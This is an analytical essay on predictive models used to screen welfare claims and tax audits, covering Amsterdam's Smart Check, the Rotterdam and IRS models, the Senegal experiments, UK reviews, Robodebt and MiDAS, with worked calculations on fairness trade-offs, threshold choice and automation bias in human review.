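Amsterdam began designing a model to screen welfare applications in 2019, the year the national childcare benefits scandal came to light, and tried hard to avoid a similar scandal. Until then, a caseworker had read each application and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written by journalists with access to the city's records, reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model, called Smart Check, to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

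Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the old process had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

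People still made the decisions after an application was flagged. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public register, describes how one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. Staff received training and written instructions against trusting the model too much. These steps could prevent a wrong refusal, but an honest applicant whom the first employee failed to clear was still investigated.

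The city first tested the Smart Check model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for applicants, and experts investigated the flagged ones again. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

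To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities and 100 with non-Western nationalities, and investigators found problems with 40 and 60 of them, respectively. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have 50 problem cases in the weighted data. Applications without problems get the opposite weights. Nationality is then unrelated to the outcome, so a feature that is only a proxy for nationality doesn't help the model predict it.

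After this reweighting, Smart Check wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened, which the city had not tested for.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and use fewer features. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal error rates for migrants as a whole could conceal unequal rates for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. The city could have tested for a gap affecting migrant women, but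 each further division leaves fewer people to compare, and eventually a test cannot distinguish discrimination from chance.

From June to August 2023 (April to July, according to the register entry), Smart Check screened all of the nearly 1,600 incoming applications. It led to more investigations than the old process, and the investigators found problems about as often as before. The bias had also reversed, and Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

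Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the gap would be about 22%. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. With twice as many wrong flags, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Or the new applicants may have differed from those in the training data, so that a correction suited to the older cases went too far. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare it with caseworkers on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, however, a person also reviewed each application. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about another year of testing.

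The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on it and another €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening, although the city's own analysis had found that their errors were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city was still choosing a biased process. He was right that the city should hold its caseworkers to the same standard. But the city had built the model to investigate fewer people and find more problems among them, and the pilot did neither, so it had a good reason to stop even if the model had not been biased.

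### Which group did the model treat worse?

Lighthouse Reports published error rates for the original model, before the reweighting. They can support opposite complaints:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
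| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

A non-Dutch applicant could object that the model flagged more than half of the non-Dutch group, and that it was far more likely to flag an honest non-Dutch person than an honest Dutch person. A flagged Dutch applicant could object that flags on Dutch people were more often wrong. Someone who believes flags should be equally reliable for every group would want equal false discovery rates. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly and thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

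The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so for Dutch applicants it is 34.58% × 39.60%, or 13.7%. If the city had flagged 40% of each group and the false discovery rates had stayed the same, it would have wrongly flagged 15.8% of Dutch applicants and 13.3% of the others. To bring the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch 13.70%, it would have had to flag about 41% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. The city therefore could not have both flagged and wrongly flagged equal shares of the two groups unless the false discovery rates changed.

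The conflict goes back to the base rates. The last two columns of figures imply that investigators considered 47% of the Dutch applicants in this sample investigation-worthy, and 60% of the others. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of investigation-worthy cases caught and *d* for the false discovery rate, the false positive rate is

*f* = *c* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / (1 − *d*)

If a model caught half of the cases worth investigating in each group, and 36% of its flags were wrong in each, its false positive rate would still be 25% for Dutch applicants and 42% for the others. When base rates differ, these three rates can't all be equal across groups unless the model makes no false flags.

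The mathematics rules out equality on all of the measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow the gaps in both the false discovery rate and the false positive rate. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict by comparing it to whack-a-mole, with any reduction in one kind of bias always increasing another. Amsterdam had to choose between the measures partly because its model was wrong about more than a third of the people it flagged.

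All the figures in the table also depend on the investigators' judgement. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the people counted as rightly flagged had done nothing wrong, and the real gap was larger than the table shows. None of the fairness measures can detect this, because they all use the investigators' findings as labels.

### Why there were more investigations

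The threshold was probably too low. If a model is well calibrated on data in which half of the applications are investigation-worthy, an application that scores 0.56 has a 56% chance of being one of them, which is odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27 to 1. The average application in that data has odds of 1 to 1, so this applicant's features multiply the odds by 1.27.

Suppose that only 7% of new applications are worth investigating. The average odds are then 7 to 93, or 0.075 to 1. Multiplying by 1.27 gives 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9%, but the model would still show 0.56. For every flagged application to have at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94.

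The 7% is only for illustration, because it is the share that the old process flagged, and nobody knows how many of the other cases had problems. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of application looked the same in the training data as among new applicants, apart from how common each was. That is doubtful, because the training data came from cases that officials had already chosen to investigate. The 9% applies only to an application at the threshold, so it does not estimate how often Smart Check's flags were right overall.

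Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low, and thought the city could easily have raised it. But that might not have removed the bias against Dutch applicants and women. A random sample would have helped the city decide where to set the threshold. If the true base rate was 7%, investigating 300 randomly chosen applications before the pilot would have estimated it to within about three percentage points.

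### What explainability contributed

Smart Check was readable, so anyone with the model could see how each feature changed a score. The city allowed more scrutiny than most agencies do. It disclosed several versions of the model, and the journalists could make up an applicant and follow how the model scored them.

But the model's curves did not show the problems that ended the project. The threshold was a separate setting, and nobody could tell from the curves whether past investigators had been fair or how the pilot's applicants would differ from earlier ones. The journalists and the city found the unequal error rates by comparing flags with the results of investigations, a method that works just as well for an opaque model. For privacy reasons, the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals for eight demographic divisions, such as gender and citizenship. The journalists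 had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Rotterdam's model was much harder to read. Lighthouse Reports describes 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. From 2017 to 2021 the city used the scores to choose about 1,000 welfare recipients a year for investigation. In its own evaluation, the city found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Age was the most important input, but the data included just 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880.

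Journalists could examine Rotterdam's model because the city gave them a working copy and accidentally revealed the training data. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and scored both. Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people who spoke it well. The city didn't release the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists couldn't tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after its own tests found bias that it could not remove.

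The comparison suggests that access to outcomes matters more to an auditor than a readable model does. The public also needs access to outcomes. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the old process and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

### Choosing what to look for in tax returns

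In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though it doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. They looked mainly at the 2014 tax year, with about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. For each return, they used the taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the gap in two ways, one that tends to understate it and one that tends to overstate it, and checked both against North Carolina voter records, which include race.

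Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes, Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. About three-quarters of the audited returns that claimed the credit were selected automatically, with no human review. In about two-thirds of the audits, the IRS held back the refund until the audit was over. Most of the audits took place by post, and people who don't reply usually lose the money.

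A taxpayer can underpay by claiming a credit they aren't entitled to or by hiding income. The IRS says its main model for auditing people who claim credits is designed to find wrongly claimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues simulated different selection rules on nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers chosen at random, a method of selection that avoids the selective labels problem. A rule designed to find wrongly claimed credits picked Black claimants more often than others. A rule designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax picked them less often, because the claimants who owed the most tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black.

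Who gets audited also depends on whether a model predicts that someone has underpaid or how much they have underpaid. Suppose one taxpayer has a 60% chance of owing $500 and another a 20% chance of owing $10,000. Ranking by probability puts the first taxpayer ahead, even though the second has the larger expected underpayment, $2,000 compared with $300. In *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Evelyn Smith, one of the researchers, explains that focusing on amounts would shift audits towards people with higher incomes, who have more to hide and are less likely to be Black.

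In Amsterdam, the measures of fairness conflicted. For the IRS, the simulations suggest that a different target would reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those audited and also uncover more unpaid tax, but auditing business income costs more than asking for a child's records by post. An accurate explanation of an individual score might have pointed to a doubtful claim for a child, but it wouldn't have shown that the model was missing other people's hidden income.

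### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

Elzayn and colleagues compared selection rules only with one another, not with experienced tax officials. Senegal's tax authority did compare selection rules with experienced officials. In *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas (2018) explains that this was tested because letting inspectors choose which firms to audit allows them to use informal knowledge but risks misjudgement, bias and corruption.

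In the experiment, inspectors chose half of the year's audits, and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half by looking for inconsistencies and anomalies in firms' tax declarations and third-party data. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion, cost more relative to what they found, and didn't reduce corruption. Another version of the paper gives the difference in evasion detected as 89%, so its size is uncertain.

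Part of the explanation may be that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the algorithm chose. They also picked larger firms than the algorithm did. In early results, *How To Target Enforcement* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Ferreira, 2021) found similar rates of evasion among the firms picked by inspectors and by the algorithm, but the same rate yields more money from a larger firm. The researchers calculate that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which they attribute to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

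The same tax authority got the opposite result when it used an algorithm to value properties in Dakar. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) describe an experiment that randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, to be valued either by officials using their own judgement or by an algorithm using satellite images and details recorded by officials. The algorithm's values were 45% closer to the market value than the officials'. A second algorithm, which used only location and built area, was 56% closer because it avoided the mistakes officials made when entering details. Owners would also find it hard to manipulate location and built area.

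The difference in labels probably explains much of the contrast. Certified assessors valued 4,916 properties for the property algorithm, so its developers could train it on reliable values. The audit researchers could not observe evasion in advance, and their algorithm used a formula closer to international best practice than to a model fitted to known outcomes. The property officials also knew less about their task than the tax inspectors did about theirs. When Knebelmann and colleagues showed the officials photographs of houses, with no owner to bargain with, the officials still undervalued the expensive ones.

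Even there, officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, and seemed to make good use of local information about them. If the government most wants to avoid overcharging the owners of those properties, the researchers suggest having officials value the cheapest fifth and using the simpler algorithm for the rest.

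## How a prediction becomes an action

An agency that checks claims for fraud or error has time to look at only some of them, whereas Senegal's tax authority could have an algorithm value every property in Dakar. Before an official opens the first file, managers decide which claims to check, in what order, how long each check may take and whether to pay the claimant in the meantime.

### Staffing sets the threshold

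Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers who can each handle 15 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours, spending 30 minutes on each. Together they can check 300 cases a day. If 10,000 new claims arrive every day, the agency has to set the threshold so that it flags 3% of them, which is close to the stricter setting in the earlier example of 10,000 claims. The number of staff determines this threshold, without anyone weighing delayed payments against overpayments.

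A manager who wants to catch more wrong claims can lower the threshold without hiring anyone, and the reviewers then have to work faster:

| | Claims flagged a day | Wrong claims among them | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 314 | 120 | 29 |
| Looser threshold | 665 | 180 | 14 |

If reviewers recognise 90% of wrong claims when they have 29 minutes for each review but only 60% when they have 14, they stop 108 wrong claims a day under either setting. The looser setting, which leaves 14 minutes for each review, puts another 291 honest claimants through a review.

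The number of claims also varies. On a day with 15,000 claims, the same staff can check only the riskiest 2%, so a claim they would have checked on Monday may go through unchecked on Tuesday. If the agency keeps the threshold fixed instead, the extra flagged claims form a queue. Reviewers find more wrong claims per day if they take the highest score first rather than the oldest case, but cases just above the threshold can then wait for weeks while riskier ones keep arriving. The people left waiting are the most likely of all those flagged to be honest.

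The effect of the queue depends on whether the agency stops payment while a claim awaits review, and for an honest claimant that choice may matter more than the model's accuracy. With 300 flags a day and a wait of ten working days, 3,000 people are waiting at any time. At the stricter threshold, about 1,850 of them have correct claims. If the agency withholds payment until the review, those 1,850 people go without it. If it keeps paying, it pays about 1,150 wrong claims for another ten working days.

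### Targeted Case Reviews

DWP made these choices on a national scale when it introduced Targeted Case Reviews in 2022. Staff review existing Universal Credit claims and ask claimants for evidence that the amount is right. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time reviewers, some working for a contractor, and an aim of saving £13.6 billion by March 2030. The number of reviews grew from 24,180 in the first year to 923,630 in 2024–25.

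As the programme grew, the share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% to 24% and then 20%. Over the three years, 243,600 of 1,149,940 reviews (21%) found an error, including those of claims that DWP had underpaid. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) notes that the 20% was below what DWP had expected, although the savings were 11% above its forecast.

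DWP's random checks found overpayments on 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims, so the reviews may not have done better than choosing claims at random. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different years and the staff who check the random sample may check more thoroughly. The reviews also began with lower-risk claims from the pandemic, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide, *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. Still, the figures are a good argument for choosing cases more carefully. If better selection raised the share of reviewed claims with errors to 40%, the same staff could find twice as many errors, or the same number by reviewing half as many people.

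In November 2026 DWP was testing a machine-learning model for this purpose in a limited live trial. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's defence that the model only helps to choose cases, that a member of staff will always decide them, and that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior official, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. DWP also argues that stopping overpayments early keeps claimants out of debt, which is true for those whose claims are wrong.

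The main objection, from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, is that about four in five reviews find no payment error, and that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. The Lab also wants claimants to know why DWP picked them for review. DWP replies, as it does about the advances model, that some of the criteria must stay confidential.

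A review can harm a claimant even when the reviewer reaches the right decision. In Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, the lab says claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes from years earlier, and risk losing the benefit if they don't. The lab wants DWP to review each claimant at most once a year. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that DWP repeatedly reviewed a claimant although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts.

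In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the results differed between groups. In its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the government gave none of these figures but said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This wording does not rule out indirect referrals. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues explain in *Targeted Case Reviews* (2023) that a claimant's failure to respond is enough to trigger a referral on suspicion of fraud. If that rule still applies, someone selected for review by a model could miss the message and be referred for suspected fraud before anyone had found a mistake in the claim.

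### Michigan and Australia

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, that issued fraud findings without human review. MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. It could spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so someone who had lost a job halfway through the quarter seemed to have worked while claiming benefits. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire and issued the finding if no answer came within about ten days.

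*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek article by Blake, reports that Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people in two years. The state later reviewed 22,000 fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay the debts MiDAS assigned them, and in 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement covering 3,000 people.

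For most people accused of fraud, no human reviewed the case unless they appealed or the state re-examined its findings. Earlier human review would have helped, but not enough. A later state review found that 44% of the fraud findings that staff had some part in were also wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used an averaging rule rather than a predictive model. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits for the other half. The yearly total is A$26,000, and the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the rule wrongly calculates an overpayment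 of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a total debt of A$5,850 that the person does not owe.

Until Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches before raising a debt, often by asking the employer. The government dropped that step and left former claimants to prove the average wrong, which was hard for anyone without payslips from years ago. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Members of an appeals tribunal began ruling against the averaged debts in 2017, but each ruling covered one person, and the government kept the rule until November 2019. In 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts.

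The Robodebt calculation is simple enough to explain in a sentence, but it gave wrong answers for people with irregular work, who make up a large share of those on unemployment benefits.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why a score was high, so they had to search the file for something wrong without knowing where to start. Other cases began without a model, when investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud and the authority sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it.

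The worst damage came from the repayment demands that followed. A parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be more than €10,000. For years officials and judges believed the law required full repayment. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence. Even an official who read a file carefully and followed the rules could therefore ruin a family over a real but trivial mistake, such as a missing signature.

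Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many from immigrant families, and the government resigned in January 2021. A better model would have flagged fewer honest parents for checks, but parents who had made small mistakes would still have faced enormous debts.

### Child benefit and flight records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit, and most people who move abroad lose the right to it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC looked for claimants who had moved by matching its records against airline passenger data held by the Home Office. The match flagged anyone who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC knew this was weak evidence. The data include people who booked a flight and then cancelled, and someone who flew from Belfast but came home through Dublin and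 across the land border appeared never to have returned.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed claimants who were evidently still working in Britain. HMRC then stopped payments to the others and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. For the first full rollout, from August 2025, the experienced staff were not available in time. HMRC used temporary staff instead and moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it considered the check too complicated for them. It also began sending many claimants a 14-page letter with 73 questions.

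| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Not eligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 13%, before payment stopped | 22%, after payment stopped |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

HMRC told the auditors that staff, not an automated system, had suspended each payment. A person therefore decided all 23,794 cases, but without the record most likely to show that the match was wrong.

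The missing check explains only part of the harm. Of the 14,156 people who lost their payments and turned out to be eligible or passed the payroll check, that check cleared 5,327, or 38%. The pilot's process would probably have suspended most of the rest too, because it also stopped payment on the first day and asked questions afterwards. (Some of the rest may not really have been eligible, since HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.)

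HMRC also opened enquiries much faster than it closed them. The auditors' weekly figures imply that in one week in late October it opened 5,240 and closed about 320. Some delay was inevitable because claimants had a month to reply, but they went without the money during that month. HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October, when calls from claimants and complaints from members of Parliament increased. It had been tracking losses prevented and the share of claims that were wrong, but had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. Within two to four weeks it brought back a simpler payroll check and automatically restored 5,327 payments.

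HMRC did find many ineligible claimants with the travel data, and it estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. When it restarted the checks in March 2026, it kept using the travel data but put the payroll check first, and it now stops payment only if the claimant hasn't answered within a month. It opened only 50 new enquiries a week at first, and later 100. Waiting a month before suspending the benefit costs about £117 for an ineligible family with one child, and HMRC can try to reclaim it. That seems worth accepting to avoid cutting off families who are entitled to the money.

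### A prediction that leads to a phone call

DWP also uses a model to find families who may need help. When separated parents can't arrange child maintenance themselves, the department can collect the money from one parent and pass it to the other. *Child Maintenance Service (CMS)*, a DWP entry in the government's algorithm register, describes a model that goes through about 100,000 cases a month in which the parent is paying, and predicts which parents are likely to miss a payment. It uses boosted trees, with SHAP to explain each prediction. Caseworkers see a risk score, the facts that contributed to it, and possible actions, such as processing an outstanding change of circumstances. They check the file before acting.

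If the model is wrong, a caseworker has read a file or made a phone call unnecessarily, but no one's payments stop. The explanation is also more useful than in a fraud check, because the reasons listed may include a task the department hasn't done, which the caseworker can complete even if the prediction is wrong.

In October 2026, the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reported DWP's estimate that the project keeps another 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time equal to 49 full-time posts. The 715 cases are about 0.7% of those the model scores, which is plausible, but the figure is the department's own. A stronger test would randomly assign some high-risk cases to the usual process and compare how many in each group fell into arrears.

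DWP reports that the model's precision is 79%, but caseworkers may see more false alarms than that suggests. In the training data, 47% of cases had missed payments. If the test data had the same mix, the published figures imply that the model catches about 96% of cases with missed payments and flags 23% of the rest. If only 10% of live cases had missed payments in a given month, precision would fall to 32%. The model would then flag about 30,000 cases, or around 700 for each of the team's just over 40 caseworkers. Caseworkers would have to work from the top of the list, and families further down would get no call. It therefore matters whether the model misses some groups more than others, but DWP has not broken down its performance by demographic group.

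### Who pays for a mistake

American states have a new financial reason to check claims for food assistance. Until now, the federal government has paid for all the benefits of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income families buy food. From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of at least 6% may have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of its benefits, depending on the rate, according to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). Only nine states were below 6% in the 2025 fiscal year. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* reports that the national rate was 10.6%, which includes both overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional.

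States can save enough by reducing SNAP payment errors to justify spending heavily on software. Michigan has an error rate of 9.89% and is spending $37.5 million to reduce it. It could otherwise face a bill of $300 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. If the $300 million is a 10% share of benefit costs, getting the rate below 8% would save about $150 million a year. States also have to pay 75% of SNAP's administrative costs from October 2026, up from 50%. A caseworker who costs $80,000 a year will therefore cost the state $60,000 instead of $40,000, just when it needs more checking. The penalties are also inconsistent, because Congress let states with particularly high error rates wait up to two years longer before paying, according to *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*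 by CBPP, a research institute that opposes the change.

Several states have turned to AI. Michigan's tool looks for inconsistencies in an application before staff approve it. A senior official told state senators that it had done 17,500 reviews in three months and caught more than $150,000 in potential errors. Michigan Public attributes that sum to about 1,500 of the reviews, which would be about $100 each, while Blake attributes it to all 17,500, which would be less than $9 each. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct application. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that ranks cases by risk. The supplier says the software helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has not caused any wrongful denials or delays.

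Both states say that caseworkers make the decisions, but the error rate gives their employers a reason to prefer wrongly refusing families to wrongly paying them. As a financial commentator told Blake, the main rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away, and the government measures those mistakes separately. Suppose the software flags 100 applications with unclear income records, each for $200 a month, and 80 of the families are eligible. If caseworkers approve them all, $4,000 of the $20,000 paid each month counts as error. If they refuse them all, the 80 eligible families lose a total of $16,000 a month, and none of it adds to the rate that determines the state's bill.

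The sensible response is to ask for better evidence and pay the 80, but that takes time, and the state now pays three-quarters of the cost. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for records showing that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. These applicants may find it hardest to clear up a false flag, and if they give up, their applications can no longer count as payment errors.

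## How far officials follow predictions, including wrong ones

Agencies sometimes publish how often their caseworkers disagree with a model, to show that the caseworkers do more than rubber-stamp it. The figure is easy to collect, but two officials with the same figure can be doing very different work. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 900 right and 100 wrong, and two officials review them all:

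| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 885 | 85 | 97% | 900 |
| Official B | 900 | 70 | 97% | 930 |

Officials A and B both agree with the model 97% of the time, but A accepts 85% of its errors and B accepts 70%. The share of errors an official accepts measures over-reliance. The share of correct outputs an official rejects measures under-reliance, and it is 1.7% for A and zero for B. If rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right decision, A's reviews do not improve overall accuracy, because he introduces as many errors as he corrects.

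Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and agencies seldom know this. An accuracy figure based on reviewers' own decisions, like the DWP's figure for its advances model, measures agreement between the reviewers and the model.

An official who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without it. If Official B would have misjudged 60 of the 100 cases on her own, the model added only ten mistakes in those cases and may have prevented more than ten in the other 900. To measure the model's effect, researchers need similar cases that officials decide without it.

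De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms of over-reliance. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, refusing any of the 485 correct claims that the model flagged would be an error of commission, and paying any of the 120 wrong claims that it missed would be an error of omission. Agreement figures usually cover only flagged cases, so they leave out errors of omission.

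People can also trust a model too little. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when someone ignores a model's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if the model is more accurate than they are.

### When other evidence contradicts the score

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and hospitals. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether it also occurs in public administration, using three online experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written assessment from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers made the two conflict, so the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst assessment. They told some participants that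 an algorithm had produced the scores and the others that consultants had.

| Study | Participants | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go, score from an algorithm | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go, score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

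Most participants followed the written assessment. The source of the score made no clear difference in the first two studies, but the civil servants in the third were significantly less likely to follow a score from an algorithm than one from consultants. None of the studies found automation bias, which the researchers defined as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert.

This result is encouraging, but the task made the conflict hard to miss. Participants saw the contradicting evidence in the same table as the score, whereas a busy official may have to open a file to find it, and over-reliance often means not opening it. The scenario also had no correct answer. The researchers told participants that the score was 95% accurate, and if that had been true, ignoring it nine times out of ten might have been under-reliance.

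The civil servants answered only weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. About a third mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore think the scandal explains the result, rather than a lasting distrust of machines. But a real difference would also have been hard to detect in such a small group.

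### Advice that fits a stereotype

In the second study, the researchers also gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let the teacher go when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. This pattern is called selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

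The evidence is thin. If the name made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in 12. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score:

| Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that the contrast between the two rows could also be due to chance, so they treat the effect as applying to both kinds of advice. But the study offers little direct evidence that people follow an algorithm more readily when it confirms a stereotype. The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, with 5.0% letting the teacher go when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have wanted to look fair, since the survey panel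 had links to the government.

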